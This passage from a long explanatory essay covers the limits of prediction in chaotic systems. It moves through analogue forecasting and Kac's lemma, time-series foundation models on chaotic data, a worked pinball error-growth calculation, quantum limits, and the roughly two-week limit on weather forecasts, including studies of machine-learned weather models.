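The fraction p depends on the number of effective dimensions D, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to pin down a state among those the system actually visits. At a relative precision ε of 5 per cent, the range of each quantity divides into 20 slices. With one dimension there are 20 boxes for the state to fall in, with two there are 400, and with three there are 8,000. If the system visits all the boxes about equally often, each takes up a fraction ε^D of its time, and the record has to contain about

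M ≈ (1/ε)^D

states. For D = 3 that is 8,000 steps, or 11 months of hourly readings. For D = 20 it is about 10²⁶ steps, which at one an hour would take nearly a trillion times the age of the universe.

The formula shows how the required record grows but doesn't give its exact length. Cecconi and colleagues tested it on a simple model by Lorenz, in which a ring of variables represents the weather around a circle of latitude. At the setting they chose, a ring of 21 variables had an effective dimension of about 3.1, and one of 20 had an effective dimension of about 6.6. For the first ring, 100 states were enough to find a match within 1 per cent of the largest possible difference, which is far fewer than the formula suggests. For the second, 10 million were too few, so the effective dimension mattered much more than the number of variables.

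The derivation does not require chaos. Pendulums swinging at unrelated frequencies move regularly, but with enough of them, an observer would also wait impractically long for a past arrangement to return. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that the main limit on prediction is chaos when the forecaster knows the laws, and the number of effective dimensions when the forecaster has only past records.

In a chaotic system the two limits combine. The best match in a record of M states has a mismatch of about M^(−1/D), and putting this into the formula for the horizon gives

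T ≈ (1/λ) [ln Δ + (ln M)/D]

with the tolerance Δ as a fraction of the system's range. Each extra Lyapunov time of forecast therefore requires a record e^D times as long. That is 20 times as long for D = 3 and nearly 500 million times for D = 20.

### Why tides have few dimensions and the weather has many

A full description of the sea, down to its smallest eddies, has an enormous number of dimensions, but a forecaster who wants the water level to within a few centimetres can ignore most of them. Cecconi and colleagues demonstrated this with a model in which each of five large, slow variables was coupled to ten small, fast ones. Matching the whole state closely involved about ten effective dimensions. A rougher match involved only about three and was still good enough to forecast the slow variables. Small errors in the slow variables also grew about ten times more slowly.

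Studies of real tidal records have found between three and four effective dimensions. At 5 per cent precision, forecasting from past records therefore requires 8,000 to 160,000 hourly readings, or 11 months to 18 years of data. Many ports have records that long. The same studies estimated the rate of error growth at about 5 per day, a Lyapunov time of roughly five hours, which rules out making tide tables by following one past analogue for years. Harmonic analysis avoids this limit because it calculates the response to the Moon and Sun directly, without starting from the present water level.

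In 1969 Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily Northern Hemisphere weather records for analogues, or past states that were nearly alike, to measure how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. *An Analytic Study of the Predictability* explains that he could treat one such state as the other plus a small error and watch how they separated. Among some 3,650 states he found many mediocre matches but no good one. He also realised that mediocre matches probably separate more slowly than good ones would, so he could not measure the true growth rate of small errors from the record.

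The meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records to find two weather patterns that match to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. He concluded that with a century of records, forecasters can expect good matches only over small areas or in two or three broad features of the weather.

Forecasting from past records can be difficult even for a narrower target, such as the El Niño cycle, a slow warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, on the US government's climate.gov site, describes an attempt to forecast the cycle from the six most similar past cases, but those cases had developed in widely different ways.

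### Machine learning on chaotic records

Time-series foundation models are neural networks trained on many varied records so that they can forecast an unfamiliar series without further training. The user supplies only a short stretch of the new series, called the context. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested one such model, Chronos, on 135 chaotic systems with three to six variables each. Chronos had been trained on about 100 billion observations, none from systems of this kind.

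They ran each system from 20 starting states and gave Chronos 512 points from each run, covering about 17 Lyapunov times. Chronos then forecast the next 10 Lyapunov times, one variable at a time. For comparison, they trained five kinds of model on the same 512 points, including NBEATS, a neural network that had done well on such systems before. A forecast counted as valid until its percentage error passed 30, on a scale that runs to 200.

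Chronos's forecasts stayed valid for up to about one Lyapunov time, and its three largest versions beat every specialised model except NBEATS. In one run of a well-known chaotic system, Chronos followed the true course for more than three Lyapunov times, but its accuracy could drop sharply when the context began from a different state. The comparison favours Chronos because the specialised models had only 512 points of training data, which is very little. Zhang and Gilpin note that some of these models can forecast further with more data.

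Chronos did best when the end of the context resembled an earlier part of it, which suggested that it was copying. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned copying into a simple program. It uses the method of analogues, finding the earlier stretch most like the last few points and repeating what came next. Given 512 points of context, the program beat Chronos and five other foundation models on the same 135 systems, with about a millionth of the computation Chronos used. Chronos did better than the program when the context was short, so it must do something besides copying. Zhang and Gilpin suggest it may continue the local trend.

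Copying also explains much of the models' success after they can no longer predict a system's exact course. Some still produce forecasts with realistic statistics, such as how often the system takes each value. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduced a model called DynaMix that was designed to do this, but in Zhang and Gilpin's tests on the 135 systems, the copying program matched the true statistics even better. Copying can do this only if the system is stationary. When Zhang and Gilpin made the statistics of a series drift, Chronos's forecasts steadily got worse.

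The copying program is also subject to the limit from Kac's lemma. Zhang and Gilpin found that its error one step ahead falls with the context length L roughly as L^(−1/D), the same relation as before. Halving the error requires a context about 8 times as long for D = 3, and about a million times as long for D = 20. The program does well on the 135 systems because they have few dimensions.

A model could do better by using knowledge from outside the record, as harmonic analysis uses the astronomical frequencies. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a model on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems to learn how such systems tend to behave. They report that it can forecast unfamiliar systems, even some governed by the kind of equations that describe fluids, although it had trained only on systems with few variables. This is better evidence of learned dynamics than Chronos's results, but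 so far it seems to extend the forecast horizon only modestly. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026), Panda forecast a model food chain accurately for several cycles before its forecast went wrong. Under a strict error limit, another method, from *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026), beat trained competitors on the 135 systems, and its forecasts stayed valid for just over one Lyapunov time on average.

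The limit from Kac's lemma applies to forecasts that search past records for a match to the system's whole state. A model that learns rules for how parts of the system change can need far less data. Machine-learned weather models can learn such rules from a few decades of records because the weather in one place over the next few hours depends mostly on the air nearby.

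## Pinball: simple rules without a long forecast

Tides are easy to forecast even though the sea is complicated. Pinball has simple rules, but nobody can predict where a steel ball bouncing among a few round bumpers will be after a couple of dozen bounces. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) explains why for a simplified table, as part of an argument that chaos limits even a superintelligent machine. It was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence.

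Heninger keeps only three round discs, which form an equilateral triangle near the top of the table. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. The table is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player launches the ball and tries to make it bounce between the discs as many times as possible before it escapes.

ChaosBook, an online graduate textbook on chaos, opens with the same table and explains why the game needs a third disc. With one or two discs, nearby paths would separate and never come together again. With three, a ball leaving any disc can hit either of the others next, so over the next 12 bounces it can visit the discs in 2¹², or 4,096, different orders.

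### How the error grows at each bounce

Suppose the ball approaches a disc along a line that misses the disc's centre by a distance b. Let θ be the angle between the ball's path and a line drawn from the centre through the point where the ball strikes. Then

b = R sin θ

Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes the disc at a slightly different angle, θ + dθ, where

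db = R cos θ dθ

A ball bounces off a disc at the same angle at which it struck, so its outgoing path makes an angle of 2θ with its incoming one. The two outgoing paths therefore differ in direction by 2dθ. Both balls travel at least a distance L before they reach another disc, and over that distance they move apart by at least 2L dθ. If db₀ is the error before the bounce and db₁ the error at the next disc, then

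db₁ ≥ 2L dθ = 2L db₀ / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db₀

The last step holds because cos θ is at most 1. In a glancing collision cos θ is small, so the paths separate faster than in a head-on collision.

With Heninger's measurements, 2L/R is 5. The error after one bounce is the starting error for the next, so after N bounces

db_N ≥ 5^N db₀

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. Twelve bounces multiply an error of that size by 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disc, so if one ball hit a disc in the middle, the other would miss it. A ball moving at one metre per second could make all 12 bounces in less than a second.

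The error grows even faster than Heninger estimates, because he counts only the gap that opens between one disc and the next. He leaves out the gap that existed before the bounce and the fact that the two paths are already diverging when they reach the second disc. Including both raises the growth factor to about 6.9 per bounce even when the error grows most slowly, which happens when the ball bounces straight back and forth between two discs. At that rate, an atom-sized error reaches 2 centimetres after ten bounces.

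Better cameras extend the forecast very little. With Heninger's factor of five per bounce, an error of a tenth of a millimetre, about the width of a hair, exceeds 2 centimetres at the fourth bounce. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre exceeds it at the seventh, and an atom-sized error at the twelfth. Each fivefold gain in precision extends the forecast by one bounce, so measuring the ball a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine.

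### The quantum floor

In classical mechanics, a forecaster could always predict more bounces by measuring the ball's starting state more precisely. Quantum mechanics limits that precision because an object cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum (mass times velocity). Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the product of the two uncertainties is at least ħ/2, about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds.

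Heninger puts this floor at the width of an atom, arguing that placing the ball more precisely would make its velocity too uncertain. That is true of an electron, but a pinball is far heavier. For an 80-gram ball placed to within 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty principle allows a velocity uncertainty as small as about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. At one metre per second the ball reaches the next disc in a twentieth of a second, and in that time this uncertainty would change its position by less than 10⁻²⁴ metres.

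The real quantum floor is much lower. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated it for colliding balls by adding the uncertainty in a ball's position to the drift that its momentum uncertainty causes before the next collision. Reducing the first increases the second, and the total is smallest when they are equal. They found a minimum of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres for billiards. The same method gives about 10⁻¹⁷ metres for the pinball, ten million times smaller than an atom. An error of that size takes 22 bounces to grow to 2.4 centimetres.

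Heninger's limit of 12 bounces is therefore an engineering limit, and it is generous because, as he points out, errors in making the ball, discs, board and launcher are all much larger than an atom in practice. An engineer who overcame all these errors could predict only about ten bounces beyond the 12 before reaching the quantum limit.

Heninger explains why using quantum mechanics to make the forecast does not get around the floor. The quantum description of the ball is a wave packet, a small bump that covers the places where an observer might find it. At first the centre of the bump follows the ball's ordinary path, but each bounce widens the bump, just as it widens the gap between two nearby paths. Once the bump is several centimetres wide, another bounce or two spreads it across the whole table. The calculation then gives a probability for almost every place on the table, but nobody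 knows how to work out where an observer will find the ball.

Physicists disagree about how much everyday unpredictability comes from quantum mechanics. Albrecht and Phillips think it is the source of all practical randomness, including that of a tossed coin. By contrast, Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, calls it misleading to claim that chaos amplifies quantum uncertainty. He argues that in a completely isolated object, quantum effects would eventually suppress the chaos by blurring its finest details. His example is Hyperion, a potato-shaped moon of Saturn whose chaotic tumbling would start to calm down after about 37 years if it were isolated. But sunlight strikes Hyperion all the time, and a single particle of light disturbs its quantum state enough to prevent this. Hyperion therefore keeps tumbling chaotically, as classical mechanics predicts.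 The dispute matters little for forecasting pinball, because on either view the bounces magnify uncertainty whatever its source.

### What the simplified table leaves out

Heninger argues that a real pinball game must be harder to predict than his because it is more complicated. Some of the complications, such as bumpers that kick the ball away, do make it harder, but the size of the ball makes it easier. Heninger's formulas treat the ball as a point, while a standard pinball is about 2.7 centimetres across. Its centre moves like a point bouncing between discs that are 1.35 centimetres larger in radius, with only 2.3 centimetres between them. The larger discs have flatter curves and the flights between them are shorter, so the paths spread less, and in the gentlest case the error grows by a factor of about 3 per bounce. At that rate, an atom-sized error takes about 18 bounces to grow as large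 as one of the enlarged discs.

The number 12 thus depends on the size of the ball, the spacing of the discs and the smallest error one considers possible. The horizon is still a few dozen bounces at most in all these versions, because the error always grows exponentially.

Heninger also assumes that the player leaves the ball alone after launch, and his bound applies to a forecast made from a single measurement at the start. Someone who could measure the ball after each bounce and nudge it back on course would only have to correct the error from one bounce at a time.

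### How many balls escape

A ball can still make more than 12 bounces by luck. Nobody can predict which ball will do so, but physicists can calculate how often it happens.

ChaosBook explains the method. Imagine shooting a great many balls off one of the discs from random points and in random directions. Most of them escape at once. The starting conditions that take a ball to another disc form two narrow strips, one for each of the other discs. Inside each strip are two narrower ones for the balls that go on to hit yet another disc, and so on, which makes 2ⁿ strips after n bounces. About the same share of the remaining balls escapes at each bounce, so the fraction still in play after n bounces falls roughly as

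e^(−γn)

where γ is the escape rate.

Physicists can calculate the escape rate from periodic orbits, without following any of these balls. Periodic orbits are paths that a perfectly aimed ball would repeat for ever, such as bouncing back and forth between two discs or going round all three in a triangle. A ball that stays in play for a long time must stay close to such orbits. The faster nearby paths move away from an orbit, the smaller the share of balls that can stay near it. A calculation using only three short orbits gives the escape rate to three or four digits. For one arrangement of the discs, ChaosBook gives the rate per unit of time to about 30 digits.

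The roughest version of the method needs only the two simplest orbits. On Heninger's table, treating the ball as a point, errors grow by a factor of about 6.9 per bounce near the shuttling orbit and about 8.3 near the triangular one. These growth factors make a single path hard to forecast, but they can also be used to estimate how quickly many balls escape. Their reciprocals, 1/6.9 and 1/8.3, add up to about 0.27, so about 27 per cent of the balls that hit one disc go on to hit another, and about one in seven million makes 12 further bounces. The exact number depends somewhat on how the player launches the balls.

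### Billiards and a distant electron

Heninger's calculation concerns errors in the starting position. In 1978, Berry considered a different source of error, the weak outside forces that a forecaster leaves out. He asked how many times a billiard ball could collide before such a force completely changed its course.

Callahan (2007), in *The billiard ball example*, quotes a later retelling of the result. To predict the ninth impact, a forecaster would have to account for the gravitational pull of a person standing beside the table. Predicting the 56th would mean accounting for every particle in the universe, even an electron ten billion light years away.

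A rough calculation gives a similar number for the electron. At that distance, its gravity would move a billiard ball by about 3 × 10⁻⁹³ metres in one second. Albrecht and Phillips assume balls with a radius R of 2.9 centimetres that roll a distance L of about a metre between collisions, and they multiply the error at each collision by 1 + 2L/R, or about 70. Fifty collisions multiply it by about 10⁹², enough to make a ball miss the next one entirely. The exact number of collisions depends on how far apart the balls are.

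No one could observe this effect in a game of billiards. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that after about eight collisions, quantum uncertainty already determines which balls collide. Friction would also stop a real ball before its 30th bounce, according to *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* (2026).

Air molecules do not slow down in this way. *Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) repeats Berry's calculation for them and finds that the distant electron makes a molecule's direction completely uncertain after about 50 collisions. A molecule in a room travels at about 500 metres per second and moves about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, so 50 collisions take about ten billionths of a second. The electron is not needed for air either, since Albrecht and Phillips estimate that the quantum uncertainty in a nitrogen molecule's path is already about 18 times the molecule's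 radius by its first collision. The air pressure in the room stays steady even though the paths of individual molecules are unpredictable.

### How good players avoid the chaos

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict the ball for long. Heninger explained this by looking at professional games. Good players catch the ball with the flippers, the two levers at the bottom of the table, then aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball's motion, and try to keep it away from the bumpers.

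Catching the ball also removes the errors that have built up. A ball held still on a flipper rests in nearly the same place whatever route it took to get there, much as friction erases the effect of how a swing started. The player then has to predict only one short shot at a time.

Heninger finds the resulting game rather boring to watch. Some ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and he guesses that the designers added this feature to bring the chaos back.

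## Weather: a forecast limit of about two weeks

Air moves on many scales at once, from gusts a few centimetres across to storms thousands of kilometres wide, and forecast errors grow faster on the smaller scales. Forecasters can predict the large weather systems of the middle latitudes about ten days ahead. Most estimates of the ultimate limit are close to two weeks, though some researchers think that machine-learned models point to a much longer one.

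### How a forecast is made

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each one as uniform. It uses the equations of fluid motion to compute how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in every box change over a short time step, then repeats the calculation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best. In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used a version with more than 900 million boxes, each about 9 kilometres wide and arranged on 137 levels, and a time step of seven and a half minutes.

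Weather models represent clouds and gusts smaller than a grid box only with approximate formulas. Most models now add some randomness to these formulas because the average conditions in a box do not determine exactly what happens inside it, as Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*.

The model also needs a starting state. Satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations cannot measure everything in 900 million boxes, so forecasters begin with a first guess, usually the model's own forecast from a few hours earlier, and correct it towards the new observations. Meteorologists call this data assimilation. For a single temperature, the corrected value is

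x = f + K(y − f), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_y²)

where f is the first guess, y the observation, and σ_f and σ_y their typical errors. Suppose the first guess is 14 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 16 degrees with a typical error of half a degree. Then K is 0.8 and the corrected temperature is 15.6 degrees, with a typical error of about 0.45 degrees, smaller than either error alone. Weather centres have to do this for all the boxes together. One common method searches for the starting state from which the model passes closest to all the observations over the next several hours.

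Some error always remains, so forecasters run an ensemble of forecasts, typically 50. If 15 of the 50 show rain in a town, forecasters give a 30 per cent chance of rain. The forecasts stay close together when the atmosphere is in a predictable state and diverge quickly when it is not, so their spread also shows how predictable the weather is that day. Palmer describes how aid agencies decide in advance how likely an extreme event must be before they act, then send food, medicine and shelter when the forecast probability passes that threshold.

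To measure forecast skill, meteorologists often use the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at the surface. This height, around 5.5 kilometres, traces the large highs and lows that steer the weather below. They subtract the climatology from both the forecast and the outcome, then correlate the remainders. A perfect forecast scores 1, and by convention a forecast is useful if it scores at least 0.6. Zhang and colleagues report that by late 2018, ECMWF's best single forecasts stayed above that level for about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier. Hurricane forecasts improved even faster. In 2016, the average error in the predicted position of Atlantic storms five days ahead was smaller than the two-day error had been in 1990.

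### Two butterfly effects

"The butterfly effect" refers to two different ideas, both from Edward Lorenz. The first comes from the model of chaos he published in 1963, which has only three equations. Errors in the model grow exponentially, as they do in pinball, so every tenfold improvement in the starting data extends the forecast by the same amount of time, with no upper limit.

Lorenz introduced the butterfly in a 1972 talk by asking whether the flap of its wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Palmer points out that this talk drew on a different paper, from 1969, about fluids that move on many scales. Errors in the position and strength of large low-pressure systems double about every three days, but errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside clouds double faster still. Small errors therefore spoil the forecast of the small eddies first, then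 of larger ones, and finally of the whole weather system. Lorenz proposed that this takes a finite time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

A short calculation shows how this can happen. An eddy of size ℓ in which the air moves at speed v turns over in a time τ = ℓ/v. This is also roughly how long an error that has scrambled eddies of that size takes to scramble eddies twice as large. In ordinary turbulence, large eddies break up into smaller ones and pass on their energy at the same rate at every size. An eddy holds energy of about v² per kilogram and passes it on in about one turnover, so the rate is v²/τ, or v³/ℓ. If this is the same at every size, v grows as ℓ^(1/3), and therefore

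τ ∝ ℓ^(2/3)

Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last step, up to the largest eddies, takes a time τ₀, the one before takes 0.63τ₀, the one before that 0.63²τ₀, and so on. Even if the error starts in infinitely small eddies, the total time is

T = τ₀ (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ₀

If the last step takes five days, for example, the horizon is 13.5 days. A forecaster who can observe everything larger than a thousandth the size of the largest eddies can predict 99 per cent of the way to that horizon. Observing everything smaller would add only about three hours.

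Palmer illustrates the same point with a simpler series, in which each halving of the size of a model's grid boxes extends the forecast by half as much as the previous halving. If a model could forecast seven days ahead and the first halving added 3.5 days, further halvings could never extend the forecast beyond 14 days, however powerful the computer.

The result depends on how the flow's energy is divided between large and small eddies. If the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) falls as k^(−p), the turnover time varies as ℓ^((3−p)/2). Ordinary turbulence has p = 5/3, so the turnover time varies as ℓ^(2/3). At p = 3, every step takes equally long and the series has no finite sum, so observing ever smaller eddies would extend the forecast without limit, as in the 1963 model. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz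 and Craig, 2026) reports that in the atmosphere p is close to 3 for patterns larger than about 400 kilometres and close to 5/3 for smaller ones. The sum is still finite, because there are only about four doublings between 400 kilometres and the largest storms, and the steps below 400 kilometres form a convergent series.

In real air, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, which ends the series. Below that size, errors grow exponentially again, so better data would extend the forecast without limit, but each large improvement would add only a few seconds. Nobody has proved from the equations of fluid motion that the finite limit exists. Lorenz's 1969 model also left out some of the processes that drive real storms (Vonich and Hakim, 2025, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*), so an estimate in days has to come from more complete simulations.

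### Estimates of the limit

In one of the most detailed estimates, Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's model for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as the real measurement errors of the time, and ten more with differences a tenth as large. The forecasts took 10 to 12 days to spread as far apart as they could with realistic errors, and 14 to 15 days with the smaller ones. They concluded that reducing the starting errors to a tenth of their present size would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Halving the errors would add about two days, and cutting them by a fifth would add about one.

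Individual forecasts were badly wrong at 15 days even when they started with a tenth of the usual error. The main forecast made 15 days ahead missed a severe cold spell in northern Europe in early January 2016. One of the forecasts with the smaller starting error predicted slightly mild weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures turned out normal or a little warm.

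The growth of the spread closely followed the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

where ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum. The term αε is ordinary exponential growth in the large weather systems. The constant β represents error that keeps arriving from thunderstorms and other small-scale motion, even after a nearly perfect start. While the error is small, the last bracket is close to 1, and solving the equation for the time at which an initial error δ reaches the tolerance Δ gives

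T ≈ (1/α) ln[(Δ + β/α) / (δ + β/α)]

This is the usual formula for chaos when β = 0, but any positive β makes the forecast horizon finite even with a perfect start (δ = 0). When Zhang and colleagues used their fitted equation to reduce the initial error to one part in ten billion, the forecast lasted hardly longer than with the tenfold improvement.

These experiments compare a model with itself, so they measure the real atmosphere's limit only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues also ran one pair of forecasts on an American model with 3-kilometre boxes and found similar error growth over ten days, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of the European model. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method and the experiments, and the team defended its estimate of up to five days in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is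 the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

Selz and Craig ran a similar test with ICON, a German physics-based model, using ten sizes of initial error from the present level down to a thousandth of it. Each reduction down to about a tenth of the present level extended the forecast horizon by the same amount, as in the 1963 model. Further reductions added less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. They counted a forecast as failed when its spread reached a quarter of its maximum energy. This is a stricter tolerance than waiting for the spread to stop growing, so their figure is compatible with 14 to 15 days. Vonich and Hakim report that other simulations that resolve thunderstorms gave slightly longer limits, about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

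The limit is much shorter for small features. Zhang and colleagues put it at under ten days for patterns smaller than 1,000 kilometres, under five for those smaller than 400, and under three for those smaller than 200. The cloud forecasts for the eclipse of 12 August 2026 roughly fit these limits. Forecasters gave five days' notice of cloud along a coast hundreds of kilometres long, but a few hours' notice at most for one site in Oviedo. The comparison is loose because the limits describe winds several kilometres up, while coastal cloud also depends on the sea and the mountains, whose locations are fixed.

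### Weather models that learn from past data

Since about 2022, researchers have trained neural networks to forecast the weather without giving them the equations of fluid motion. The training data are usually about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each output back in as the next input gives a longer forecast.

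These models match or beat the best physics-based ones on many standard measures. Once trained, they also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. A few decades of records are enough partly because a network can learn from a storm in one region how to forecast a similar storm in another.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) tested one of these networks, Pangu-Weather, by starting several forecasts from states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual measurement error. The differences grew slowly from the start, whereas in a physics-based model they grew very quickly at first and then more slowly. If the real atmosphere behaved as Pangu-Weather does, better data could extend forecasts without limit.

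Palmer's explanation is that observations are tens of kilometres apart, so the starting data contain almost no reliable information about the smallest motions, and the error at that scale is already about as large as it can get. A network trained on such data therefore has no examples of a tiny error growing into a large one. This does little harm to present forecasts because measurement errors are still large enough to limit them well before the butterfly effect does, as Sidik (2023) notes in *AI meets its match*.

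In their 2026 study, Selz and Craig ran the test on six networks with very different designs, including one that combines a neural network with a conventional fluid solver. None reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. Pangu-Weather showed no rapid early growth, and neither did Aurora, which has five times as many adjustable parameters. Some of the others showed it, and GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, seemed to have a limit of about 15 days. But this growth came largely from rounding errors on graphics processors, which were larger than the tiny differences under test, and was unrelated to storms. On ordinary processors, two of the models showed no rapid growth, and GraphCast's apparent limit moved to 17 days.

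Newer networks produce an ensemble by adding random variation as they run. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In all four, uncertainty moved from smaller to larger scales over five days, as it should. The researchers also report that the networks fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. At a scale of 400 kilometres, three of the four began close to their maximum spread, so it had little room to grow. Only the fourth began with much less, and its spread did not grow as expected. All the forecasts also started from the same date in June 2021. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of a separate study, compares the fine detail in one of these ensembles to the static on an old television.

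*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the networks' accuracy and their missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining. Reanalysis data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network trained on them learns the average effect of those motions on larger weather systems, but not how they amplify errors.

One study trained twelve networks of identical design on different amounts of detail from a simple model by Lorenz, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables best, even though its Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which tiny errors grow) was about an eighth of the true one. The network trained on the full detail reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times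 worse.

Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with different time steps, showed the same pattern. The network with 24-hour steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. The one with one-hour steps amplified tiny errors much as a physics-based model does, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour network has to run 24 times to cover a day and adds some error of its own each time.

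Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, because friction and mixing erase differences, and reversing them makes every small error grow rapidly. Yet one of their networks produced useful reconstructions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere. This difference from the real atmosphere seems to come from the training data rather than the design of any one network. That fits the finding by Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026), in *The physics of AI weather models*, that networks of different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways.

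Pangu-Weather's forecasts stay close to each other for a long time, but they stop being useful after nine or ten days, about as soon as those of ECMWF's physics-based model. The slow divergence between a network's forecasts is therefore not evidence that the atmosphere is more predictable than physicists thought, because it doesn't measure how fast those forecasts diverge from the actual weather.

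### Skill at 30 days, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim more directly that the limit is longer. They looked for a starting state that would make GraphCast follow the real weather for a month. For each date, they ran the network forward, compared the forecast with the actual weather, and calculated how each number in the starting state should change to reduce the error. They repeated this many times while lengthening the forecast from two days to as many as 32. Weather centres do something similar over several hours when they assimilate data.

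Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times in 2020. It worked every time and reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a subset of 61 cases, computed at higher precision and fitted to the full 32 days, forecasts at day 15 were about as accurate as ordinary ones at day 5, and they remained useful for 27.5 days. The changes to the starting state were no larger than typical measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim argue that no such starting states should exist if small-scale errors destroyed all forecasts within two weeks. They think small errors may affect the large weather systems only weakly.

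But a starting state chosen with knowledge of the later weather can make up for disturbances that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose, for example, that a rule repeatedly doubles a number and drops anything before the decimal point, and that an outside influence nudges the number by up to a millionth after each doubling. A forecaster who knows the exact starting number but not the nudges may be off by a tenth after about 17 steps. Afterwards, someone who knows all the nudges can add half of the first one to the starting number, a quarter of the second, an eighth of the third and so on. If the same rule is applied to this adjusted number without nudges, the results stay within a millionth of the real ones for as long as the record lasts.

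The example shows that a starting state can match a month of weather even if nobody could have forecast that month. It does not prove that GraphCast's adjusted starts work this way, because GraphCast is not the doubling rule. A fairer test is to give the same starting states to a different model. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting GraphCast's own faults, though some may come from correcting real errors in the reanalysis. On average, the changes strengthened the tropical circulation, which other studies suggest is too weak in the reanalysis. Adding this average change to ordinary starting states, which requires no knowledge of a particular month's weather, reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent.

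In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) weaken the claim further. This time they also tried keeping the starting state fixed and adjusting a small set of numbers inside GraphCast for each of 36 dates.

| What they adjusted for each date | Average reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
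| Model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Model only, with a separate adjustment for each day | 87% |

Changing the model worked almost as well as changing the starting state, so it is impossible to tell from the improvement which of them was wrong. In another test, Vonich and Hakim accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. The reduction in error in the height of the 500-hectopascal level then fell from 79 to 31 per cent for GraphCast and rose from 14 to 21 per cent for Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim now say that they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting (matching the quirks of one record) begins, and that they are therefore less certain of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

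The limit of about two weeks is therefore still the best estimate, though all the evidence for its exact length comes from models. To overturn it, someone would have to find such starting states using only the observations available at the time, then make useful forecasts from them three or four weeks ahead, which nobody has done yet.

### What stays predictable beyond two weeks

The two-week limit applies to the weather at a particular moment. Averages over larger areas and longer times can be predicted further ahead, because averaging cancels some of the errors and reveals slower influences. For large-scale patterns, ensemble forecasts can beat climatology up to about 23 days ahead, according to work that Vonich and Hakim cite.

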